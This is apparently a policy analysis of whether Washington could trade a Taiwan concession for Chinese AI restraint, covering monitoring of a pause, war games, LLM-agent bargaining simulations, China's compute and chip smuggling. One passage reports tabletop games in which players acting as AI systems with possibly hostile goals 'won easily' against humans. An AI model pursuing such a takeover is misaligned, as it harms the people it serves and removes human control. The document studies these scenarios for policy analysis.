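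The controls can also make China's chips harder to count. Legal purchases leave records, but smugglers have good reason to destroy theirs. And if China can't buy foreign chips, it will make more of its own in factories that foreign inspectors can't enter. Those factories are large and need complicated machines, many of them foreign, so inspectors could start with records of machine sales. But they would then have to estimate how many usable chips each factory had made over several years, and a modest error could allow China to hide a large stock.

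The controls probably help inspectors more than they hurt them while China still depends on foreign chips and machines, but that advantage shrinks as Chinese production grows. They would help most if Washington used them to get an early count of China's chips, by offering licences in return for inspections while American chips were still worth having.

Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries are the easiest to count, and the host country can switch them off. The November 2026 rule already requires licences for larger rentals, with a threshold roughly 47 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Washington will learn more about China's compute if it grants licences in return for regular reports, but refusing most of them will push Chinese companies towards chips in China that Washington can't see.

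### A lasting concession for a breakable promise

A Taiwan concession would have to make up for the weaknesses in any Chinese promise. Gan doesn't include transfers between the two countries, but adding one to his example shows when it would help. Suppose first that both countries gain equally from a pause, and that Washington adds a permanent concession from which it loses 0.3 and Beijing gains 0.3. China keeps the concession whether it complies or cheats, so cheating is just as tempting as before. But Washington now gains only 1.2 from the pause, so it will fund less monitoring. The time monitors need rises from 6.89 to 8.62 months, and the agreement stops working around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

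A concession works better if China expects to lose an open race. When the leader could expect 60% of the control, the agreement lasted only until month 2.9 because China had too little to gain from it. A permanent concession worth 0.12 would make the two countries' gains equal and extend the agreement to about month 6. If Washington could withdraw the concession if it caught China cheating, the agreement would last until about month 8. A larger concession would shorten the agreement again because Washington would have too little to gain.

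So there is a case for a small concession that Washington can take back, such as a change of wording. The case is much weaker for a large or lasting concession, such as a long delay in arms sales or an end to US readiness to defend Taiwan.

China could break its promise much faster than Washington could make up for missing weapons or restore an abandoned defence. Eighteen months into Gan's pause, China would need about seven months to overtake the United States. The cheapest monitoring that still deterred cheating would take more than 18 months on average to discover a secret programme. Washington might therefore learn that China had cheated only after losing the advantage it had traded concessions for.

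Beijing could narrow this gap by offering collateral that it would lose by cheating. Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips abroad could work in reverse, with China placing a large part of its compute in a third country that would shut it down after a proven violation. China would resist giving a foreign government that power. But without such a guarantee, Washington would trade a concession that could take years to undo for a promise that China could break within months.

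## What simulated negotiations and war games have found

The calculations so far assume that each government knows what it wants and acts on it. Researchers have also had people, and more recently language models, play the governments. These exercises can reveal moves that the designer of a formal model never thought of, but they don't reliably show how often real governments would make those moves.

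### Games about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Every team tries to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules in 2019. In 2024 its three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games they had overseen over nearly four years.

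In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's moves on Taiwan, and some of those games ended with China seizing TSMC's factories. There were only 43 games in all, so a third of the recent ones is at most 14 and probably far fewer. The premise also makes this outcome more likely, because players who want to win an AI race will see Taiwan mainly as a source of compute. Real Chinese leaders claimed the island decades before anyone made AI chips there. Someone also has to decide in any such game whether captured factories still work, which in reality would depend on Dutch machines and American software. The games do show that people trying to win an AI race readily think of seizing the factories, which matters if Chinese leaders come to see themselves as being in such a race.

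The AI Futures Project runs similar tabletop games, and one participant has described two of them. Players took the parts of governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves, whose goals might be friendly or hostile to people. In the "Plan A" game, the American government feared AI more than the participants expect the real one to, and it led an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The humans kept control easily. In the "Optimal China" game, the Chinese government feared losing control of AI and refused to accept American dominance, and the AI systems won easily.

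The participant attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States was ahead, so it could win the race and accept some risk that AI would take over. China was therefore happy to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. If that is right, a president who wanted a joint pause would not need to add a Taiwan concession. In the other game, China had nothing to offer an American government that wasn't worried about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Two games are too few to tell how much of this came from the roles and how much from the players.

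Taiwan became more important partway through the Optimal China game, after missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. For example, if all the AI chips in use equalled 24 months of Taiwan's output, one more month of production would add about 4% to the total. If strikes then destroyed three quarters of those chips, one more month would add about 17% to what remained. A promise about Taiwan that mattered little to either side before the strikes could therefore determine which side had more compute after them.

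The group's written scenarios each follow a single storyline, so they show what its members consider plausible rather than what players chose. The first, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In the version where the United States slows down, the two countries reach a deal that gives China resources in space, according to TBPN Digest's *AI-2027 scenario* (2025), which does not mention Taiwan. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that such a deal might come about if China were about to lose the race by three months and considered striking American data centres. In the best case, that danger would bring both sides to negotiate. China could then use the threat of an attack to demand things other than AI limits.

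*AI 2040*, the group's later scenario, assumes that Taiwan will provide the cooperation needed to control the supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that the relevant factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is part of the problem to be solved. Because the scenario assumes Taipei's cooperation, it can't show what would happen if Taipei rejected a bargain made without it, which Paal thought could start a war.

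### Language models bargaining over chips

Language models can play such games far more cheaply than people can. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well models predict the effects of AI policies. In a case study, language-model agents played 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022. These included the American and Chinese governments, companies from both countries, foreign makers of chipmaking equipment, the European Union, India, TSMC and Taiwan. Each agent received its actor's public record, aims and red lines. The agents ran on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, under three sets of rules.

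| What the agents could do | Result |
|---|---|
| Argue and look for allies, over ten rounds | Positions changed 1 time in 370 with DeepSeek and 13 times in 390 with Qwen |
| Propose joint actions and accept or reject them, over six rounds | 77 coalitions, none with both an American and a Chinese member |
| The same, but each agent had to include a rival | 72 coalitions, of which 37 had members from both sides |

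The agents' positions depended more on their interests than on their nationality. The two American political actors wanted stricter controls. The companies on both sides, along with the European Union and India, wanted to adjust the rules to allow more sales. Only the agents playing the Chinese government and Taiwan wanted to keep the controls as they were, in the Chinese government's case because the controls justified a drive for self-reliance.

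Taiwan's agent reasoned that the silicon shield depends on the island's factories staying indispensable. TSMC's agent disagreed and sided with the other companies. Trading looser chip controls for calm in the strait could therefore be less harmless to Taiwan than it seems. If easier access to tools and chips helped China build factories that could replace Taiwan's, Taipei might see the trade as a loss even while TSMC welcomed it. But Le and colleagues didn't test whether the shield works, and Taiwan's agent may only have repeated a familiar argument.

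When the agents could act together, they funded two rival programmes. The American side planned an Arizona factory closed to China and a packaging line shared with Taiwan. The Chinese side planned a $50 billion national chip fund and another $20 billion for AI processors. Agents on opposite sides had wanted the same adjustments to the controls, but they made no joint commitments.

The agents that had to include a rival agreed on several kinds of deal. One would allow sales of chips below a performance limit that both sides could verify. Another would exempt older chips, of the 28-nanometre generation and above, and set up a joint research fund. A third would exchange market access for an end to Chinese retaliation. A fourth was a "compute-for-safety exchange", but Le and colleagues don't say what either side would have had to do. None of the deals covered the most advanced chips.

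A single change to the instructions raised the share of coalitions that crossed the US-China divide from zero to about half, so Le and colleagues warn against reading the 77 coalitions as evidence that the two countries won't cooperate. The models apparently default to having Americans and Chinese work separately, a pattern they could have absorbed from years of news and commentary. Their training text also ran to about 2024, well after the controls they were reacting to, so an agent that proposes a factory in Arizona may be drawing on text about the one TSMC was already building. Both models come from Chinese companies, and their training may also affect how they play Taiwan.

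Le and colleagues checked some of the models' predictions against outcomes, but not the deals. On whether a policy would help or harm each actor, a single model that considered all the actors at once scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separate agents, the setup that produces coalitions, were less accurate, scoring 0.65, and 0.70 after three rounds of messages. In another case, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to supply computing power jointly to an American research programme. Both companies did contribute, but they made parallel commitments to the government and had no deal with each other. A simulation about Taiwan could similarly identify who would give something up but not the form an agreement would take.

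The agents also drew on *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which Le and colleagues gave them as a minor source of expectations about the future. Any resemblance between the agents' deals and the AI Futures Project's is therefore not independent support for either.

### War games set in the strait

Some war games about Taiwan have included its chip industry since before the chip controls. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022) described one run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which chip production in Taiwan suddenly stopped. Nobody knew whether a Chinese cyberattack was to blame, and the uncertainty alone caused an international crisis. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), which covered a RAND tabletop exercise on reliance on Taiwan's chips, concluded that Washington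 should respond together with its allies, whereas a bilateral bargain over Taiwan would mean acting without them.

More recent games have focused on pressure short of an invasion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, ran an exercise called "Energy Siege" in which players responded to cyberattacks and bureaucratic obstruction that grew into an undeclared energy quarantine, then a long quarantine, and finally a crisis in which the United States and the other G7 countries did not intervene at once. According to FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), cutting the island's imports of liquefied natural gas to a trickle would halve its grid capacity. Taiwan's leaders would eventually have to choose between supplying electricity to hospitals, schools and homes and supplying it to chip factories.

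The halving results from how Taiwan generates electricity, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone played. China could therefore stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips without damaging a factory, and restart it by letting the gas ships through. China could then offer to lift a quarantine in return for a Taiwan concession, and American AI companies would have a strong interest in Washington accepting. FDD recommends preparing Taiwan to hold out, because it expects Beijing's advantages to shrink if the island survives the early pressure.

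Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Taiwan's Resilience* describes a game in which experts in Taiwan played through a similar crisis set in 2030. The game's seven moves ranged from military patrols to energy shortages and financial contagion, and the organisers wanted to see how markets, foreign workers and industries would react. Games like this are better suited to studying a bargain than invasion games are, because a government under economic pressure has time to negotiate.

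Graduate students at George Mason University played a 2026 game in teams representing Taiwan, Japan and the United States, with another team as China. According to the Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation*, the designers set out to model an assault that began with a quarantine and escalated to a direct attack. A game built around an attack can help students practise responding, but it can't show whether a concession would have prevented the attack.

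One exercise, in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), compared two American approaches to the same crisis. A human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council. The AI acted cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan. The humans escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that they regarded China's attack on an American satellite as an act of war, and China backed down.

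This result is much weaker evidence for holding firm than it looks. If whoever played China would have invaded half the time regardless of what Washington did, a pair of games would still produce an invasion against the AI and a retreat against the humans one time in four. The human team also didn't hold firm on Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. It decided that they could not be defended and did not authorise force to protect them. The better outcome therefore came from giving way on those islands while taking risks over the blockade, which resembles Treisman's argument for yielding in one place to hold another.

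### The trade that players have not tried

No designer of these exercises appears to have asked players to consider a concession on Taiwan in return for AI restraint. Players in some of the AI games could negotiate freely, so someone may have suggested it, but the published accounts don't describe such an offer. When an exercise or scenario produced a deal on AI, the United States conceded something else, such as compute, a joint pause or a share of space. That doesn't show that the players would have rejected a concession on Taiwan. The agents in the *GPS-BENCH* case, for example, were discussing export rules and had little reason to bring up Taiwan's defence.

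The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that, if Taiwan's factories survived a blockade or a war, their output could become part of a settlement. China might allow exports to the United States to resume in return for political concessions, or demand chips for itself. This could happen even if China had seized only some outlying islands. Such a trade over Taiwan would be made under pressure, in exchange for chips rather than AI restraint.

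A useful test would repeat the same crisis many times and let the American team offer a concession in only half the games. The organisers would secretly give the Chinese team limited aims in some games and ambitious aims in others, to see whether the American players could tell the difference, as Glaser's bargain requires. They would also need a separate Taiwanese team that could refuse.

The main obstacle to measuring a concession's effect is the number of games required. If a concession cut the chance of an invasion from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 games with the offer and 120 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Intelligence Rising took nearly four years to reach 43 games. Even with enough games, players may take chances that a real leader would not, because they don't risk losing an army or being overthrown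 if they order an invasion.

Language models could play 240 games quickly, but they would face no real consequences for their decisions either. They would also rely heavily on what people have written, and few people have written about this trade.

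## What the chip controls have done to China's computing power

Nobody has tried trading a Taiwan concession for AI restraint, but the chip controls have been in force since October 2022, and researchers have studied their effects extensively. The United States has less reason to trade a concession on Taiwan for Chinese restraint if the controls keep China far behind in compute. If China gets the compute it needs anyway, refusing a deal protects less than it seems to.

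### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's top arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, combines sales estimates with company accounts in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and, because it measures ownership, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates the compute Chinese developers can use.

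ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to include everything.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
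| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article worked from the compute needed to train and run China's models. It found a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, and reached 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet of chips does useful work only 20% of the time. The agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it seems, because assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million.

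China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* argues that Western counts miss much of China's computing capacity, and cites a Chinese ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). But if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 chip does 989 trillion a second, its figure equals about 1.9 million H100s. That is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

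### What Huawei can make

Huawei supplies about 78% of Chinese-made AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Using the ends of Epoch AI's error ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

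Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory that Huawei could obtain. Most AI chips use a very fast kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. It estimates that 430,000 of this year's chips use HBM that was stockpiled or was smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, 240,000 use Chinese HBM and the other 750,000 use slower memory. The smuggling figures are the least certain, since Epoch AI inferred them from jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

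With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits that gap into the usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia's advantages are

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200,

and in 2028 they would be

11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Chinese memory makers would have caught up a great deal by then, but Nvidia's processors would have pulled further ahead.

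Processors are Huawei's other weakness because China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and costly. SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC will fit for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

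Yields matter as much as density, and defects hurt large chips most. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI processors would work at the same defect rate. The same formula gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre processors in Huawei's best chip of 2025 and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre ones it has since switched to. Huawei seems to have accepted smaller processors to get more that work. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei chip takes around eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

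For now, memory limits China's AI chip production more than SMIC's chipmaking capacity does. A 2025 forecast from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave SMIC enough advanced capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month in the forecast's baseline scenario. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei moved the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters in September 2026 but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The earlier launch does not increase Huawei's memory supply.

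### An H200, an H20 and a Huawei chip

The difference between the chips in dispute is easiest to see with a cluster of a definite size. ChinaTalk's second article supposes that China has the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s for training. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, the H20 has about 15% of it, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has about 51%. Matching the cluster with Huawei's chip would therefore take

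128,000 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 253,000 chips.

Speed of access to memory gives a different answer. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second and the other two chips 4.0.

| Chip | Number needed to match the cluster's arithmetic | Number needed to match its memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 853,000 | 154,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 253,000 | 154,000 |

Training a model depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic speed, while running a finished model often depends on its memory speed. The disagreement over how much H20 sales help China is partly about which use matters more.

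The 253,000 Huawei chips would use up nearly four fifths of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nvidia will produce the same amount of compute in about two days. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. That would take at least half of Huawei's expected output for the year.

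These comparisons overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and its chips sit idle more of the time. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on an earlier Huawei chip, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Why Chinese models trail by only a few months

Chinese AI appears to be months behind rather than years, despite the gap in computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

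The same lag in time can reflect a large or small difference in compute, depending on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI's draft treaty relied on, and the leading companies also triple the compute used to train their best models each year. Their effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or about 2.1 times (the cube root of nine) every four months. A Chinese company could therefore stay four months behind with roughly half the leaders' training compute, if it learned new methods as quickly as they did.

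China can manage that for a few companies, even with a seventh of the world's chips. The training cluster in the example is less than 5% of ChinaTalk's total. Running at half its maximum speed, it could repeat the whole training of DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, in about 18 hours. Current models need far more compute, but the leading American developers can't use all of America's compute either. Epoch AI says most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other work.

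Developers who are behind can also use published research and train their models on a leading model's answers, a practice known as distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an American model and training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Gear Live notes that nobody has adjudicated the claim. The shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese developers towards designs that need less computing power, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes more of them fitting their models to Chinese chips. More efficient designs don't close the gap for long if American companies copy them, because those companies have more chips to use them on.

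The compute gap affects how many copies of a model each country can run. Five American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, five times ChinaTalk's count for all of China. If both sides had equally good models and used their chips equally well, the American companies could put five times as many AI agents to work on research, software or cyberattacks. Tests of each side's best model don't measure this advantage, which will matter more as companies use AI to do more of their AI research.

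### Chips that get round the controls

Some of China's computing power comes from chips smuggled in despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these, Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

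Two cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, although in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If no chips from either case reached China, the total from known cases would fall to about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

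Other evidence makes that unlikely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Bloomberg found two of Nvidia's newest server racks listed as loan collateral at Chinese banks, according to Il Giornale's *Nvidia, trovati in Cina i chip esportati illegalmente*. SemiAnalysis, which tracks chips from factory to buyer, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure, excluding the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. This is above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and it covers a period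 longer by most of a year.

Renting restricted American chips through foreign cloud services was legal until November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology this way. The company INF Tech rented 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. If they were the common B200 model, they had about as much computing power as 5,750 H100s. How much computing power China rents in total is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that rented chips provide 36% of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*.

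The November rule should reduce that share. It gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, and it requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for companies with American headquarters that file monthly reports. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) reports that within two weeks, Nvidia's resellers were telling small cloud companies to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. If every rented chip disappeared, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, but nobody yet knows how many licences the Commerce Department will grant.

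### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls have the stronger argument about quantity. Huawei's production has roughly tripled in two years, from 507,000 chips in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. Critics can cite that growth as proof that pressure made China build its own chips, but much of it depended on foreign parts. Huawei had a stockpile of more than 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, some of them bought through a front company, and its best chip of 2025 used South Korean memory. Those chips are better evidence that the controls came late and had gaps than that China is self-sufficient.

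The critics' case is stronger on the controls' longer-term effects. Nvidia built its software lead by working with demanding customers who found faults in its software. The controls have pushed Chinese developers to find the faults in Huawei's. Epoch AI, which is otherwise sceptical of Huawei's prospects, thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the rental rule would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

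It is much less clear that selling China more chips would stop its drive to make its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the looser American sales policy does not appear to be changing China's pursuit of its own chips and software. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025. If China would build up Huawei under either policy, the controls are not much to blame for it, and American chips would add to the supply Huawei provides.

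The controls have cost Nvidia revenue, but the loss is easy to overstate. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese market has since fallen to zero, and Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, 5.9 million Nvidia chips would bring in $236 billion, so another $18 billion would add less than 8%. Nvidia might gain even less than that, because while memory is scarce everywhere, it could often sell the same chip to someone outside China. If demand for AI chips fell, the Chinese market would be worth considerably more to Nvidia and its shareholders.

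### How long the advantage lasts

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Per chip, Nvidia's arithmetic speed is now about 7 times Huawei's, and the ratio should grow to about 17.5 in 2027. Projections beyond that are less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

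Huawei also plans to stack processors, which would get round some of the limits of SMIC's machines. It expects to do this in its AI chips from 2030, while Nvidia should start in 2028 with finer circuits. American controls cover few of the machines that bond the layers together. Besi is a leading maker of those machines, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Washington could try to prolong its lead by controlling these machines too, if the countries that make them agreed.

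Whether the United States should keep the controls or trade them depends partly on how quickly its advantage shrinks. Suppose the advantage is worth 10 units a year. Over five years it would be worth 50 if it held steady, but only 30.5 if it shrank by a quarter each year. A Chinese promise worth 40 would therefore justify trading the controls only in the second case. Epoch AI's projections suggest that the advantage has hardly begun to shrink. China will probably need American chips most in 2027 and 2028, after its stock of foreign memory has run out and before its own production has grown enough, so Washington can wait a year or two without losing much of what it could get for licences. This all assumes that no war stops TSMC's factories.

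A relative lead also doesn't cap China's compute. Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would equal 60–90% of all the AI compute the leading designers had sold worldwide by early 2026. The controls could reassure American officials for several years if they mainly fear that China will overtake the United States. But officials who fear what anyone could do with that much compute, including by accident, would still need a Chinese promise of restraint by the end of the decade, because the controls only delay China from reaching that level.

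## Whether cutting China off from chips makes an attack on Taiwan more likely

The American lead in compute will last only as long as TSMC's factories keep running. Some analysts think the chip controls have raised the risk of a war that would shut the factories down. Others think the right controls would help prevent a war, and still others think chips have little influence on whether China attacks. The debate is about the "silicon shield", a phrase used for two different claims.

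### What the silicon shield is supposed to do

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000, long before companies bought thousands of chips to train AI models. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) describes how Taiwan's leaders have since used it to claim that China will not invade because it depends on the island's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason.

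Either claim could be true without the other. Chip controls mostly affect China's reliance on Taiwan, because they reduce what it can buy there, while new factories in Arizona mostly affect American reliance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that American reliance gives Washington a major stake in peace but does not make a war between China and Taiwan less likely. The second point goes a little too far, because Chinese leaders who expected the United States to fight for its chips would have one more reason not to attack.

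Countries that depend on a supplier don't always fight for it, though. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares Taiwan with the American South, which grew about three quarters of the world's cotton in 1861 and expected this to secure its survival in the Civil War. Cotton was easier to replace than Southern leaders had thought, and Britain, their main customer, never joined the war. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, so Taiwan has more time than the South did. McCallion thinks Taipei has used that time badly, because its faith that chips will protect it has probably contributed to its low defence spending.

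### What China would lose, and what it might gain

If China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, a war that destroyed the factories that make them should cost China less. In February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated what China and others would still lose in the first year of a crisis.

| Scenario | Taiwan's GDP | China's GDP | US GDP | World GDP | Likelihood over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
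| War between the US and China | −40% | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% | Low |
| Full blockade of Taiwan | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% | Low |
| Higher tensions without a major crisis | No figure | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% | Highest of the five scenarios |

The other two scenarios are the status quo and a reconciliation between Taipei and Beijing. The world would lose about $10.6 trillion in the war scenario, close to the figure in Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (January 2024).

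The economists based these numbers on estimates of the damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling markets. They assumed that output in industries that use chips would fall in line with chip supply, because a car or phone missing one essential part can't leave the factory. They also assumed that the war would stay in Asia and the Pacific, that nobody would use nuclear weapons and that the disruption would last a year, though they think a few months of fighting is plausible. The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. Stockpiles could reduce the losses, while a collapse in AI investment or a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals could increase the American loss.

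China would therefore still have a lot to lose, more than three years after the controls began. A blockade of Taiwan would shrink China's economy by nearly three times as much as America's in percentage terms, mostly because of the chip shortage. The controls cover only the most powerful chips and the means of making them, but Chinese factories also need ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. Taiwan has 31% of the world's capacity for less advanced logic chips and 62% for the most advanced. The 62% figure is evidently based on a broader definition of "most advanced" than the 90% figure.

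A rough calculation suggests that the controls have changed China's economic losses very little. China's economy is worth around $19 trillion a year, so a loss of 11% would be about $2 trillion. The H20 chips that China bought before Washington restricted them in April 2025 cost almost $18 billion, which is less than 1% of that loss. Losing a chip can cost a company far more than the chip's price, but even if the true loss were ten times as large, it would be less than a tenth of the total. China's total imports of Taiwanese chips would be a poor measure of the loss, because customs figures combine AI processors with cheap chips and include many that Chinese factories put into products for export.

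But GDP doesn't measure military power or progress in AI, and Chinese leaders may care more about those. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) focuses more on what China could take from the United States than on what China would lose. America's narrow lead in AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, and the controls keep China from matching those chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they could try to even the race by cutting off the supply, which wouldn't require capturing a working factory.

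Bloomberg's war scenario gives this argument some support. Outside China, production of advanced electronics would fall by 75% and production of other goods that use chips by 65%. Chinese manufacturers would lack only 30% of the chips they need, because Beijing would keep China's own output at home. China's economy would still shrink more than America's, mainly because it would lose so much trade. So an attack could improve China's relative position in chips but worsen it in almost everything else.

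The argument also holds only if Beijing believes that advanced AI will be decisive and that China can't catch up by other means. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that Xi believes AI as capable as people is imminent, and they note that China has focused on applying AI in areas such as robotics. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's Taiwan policy. The motive they describe would be strongest if the controls worked very well. As long as Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, Beijing has much less reason to risk a war to slow the United States down.

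### Selling the chips but not the machines

The October 2022 rules restricted both chips and the equipment to make them, with opposite effects on the shield. The chip restrictions make China less dependent on Taiwan immediately, while the equipment restrictions prolong that dependence by slowing the growth of a Chinese industry that could replace Taiwan's.

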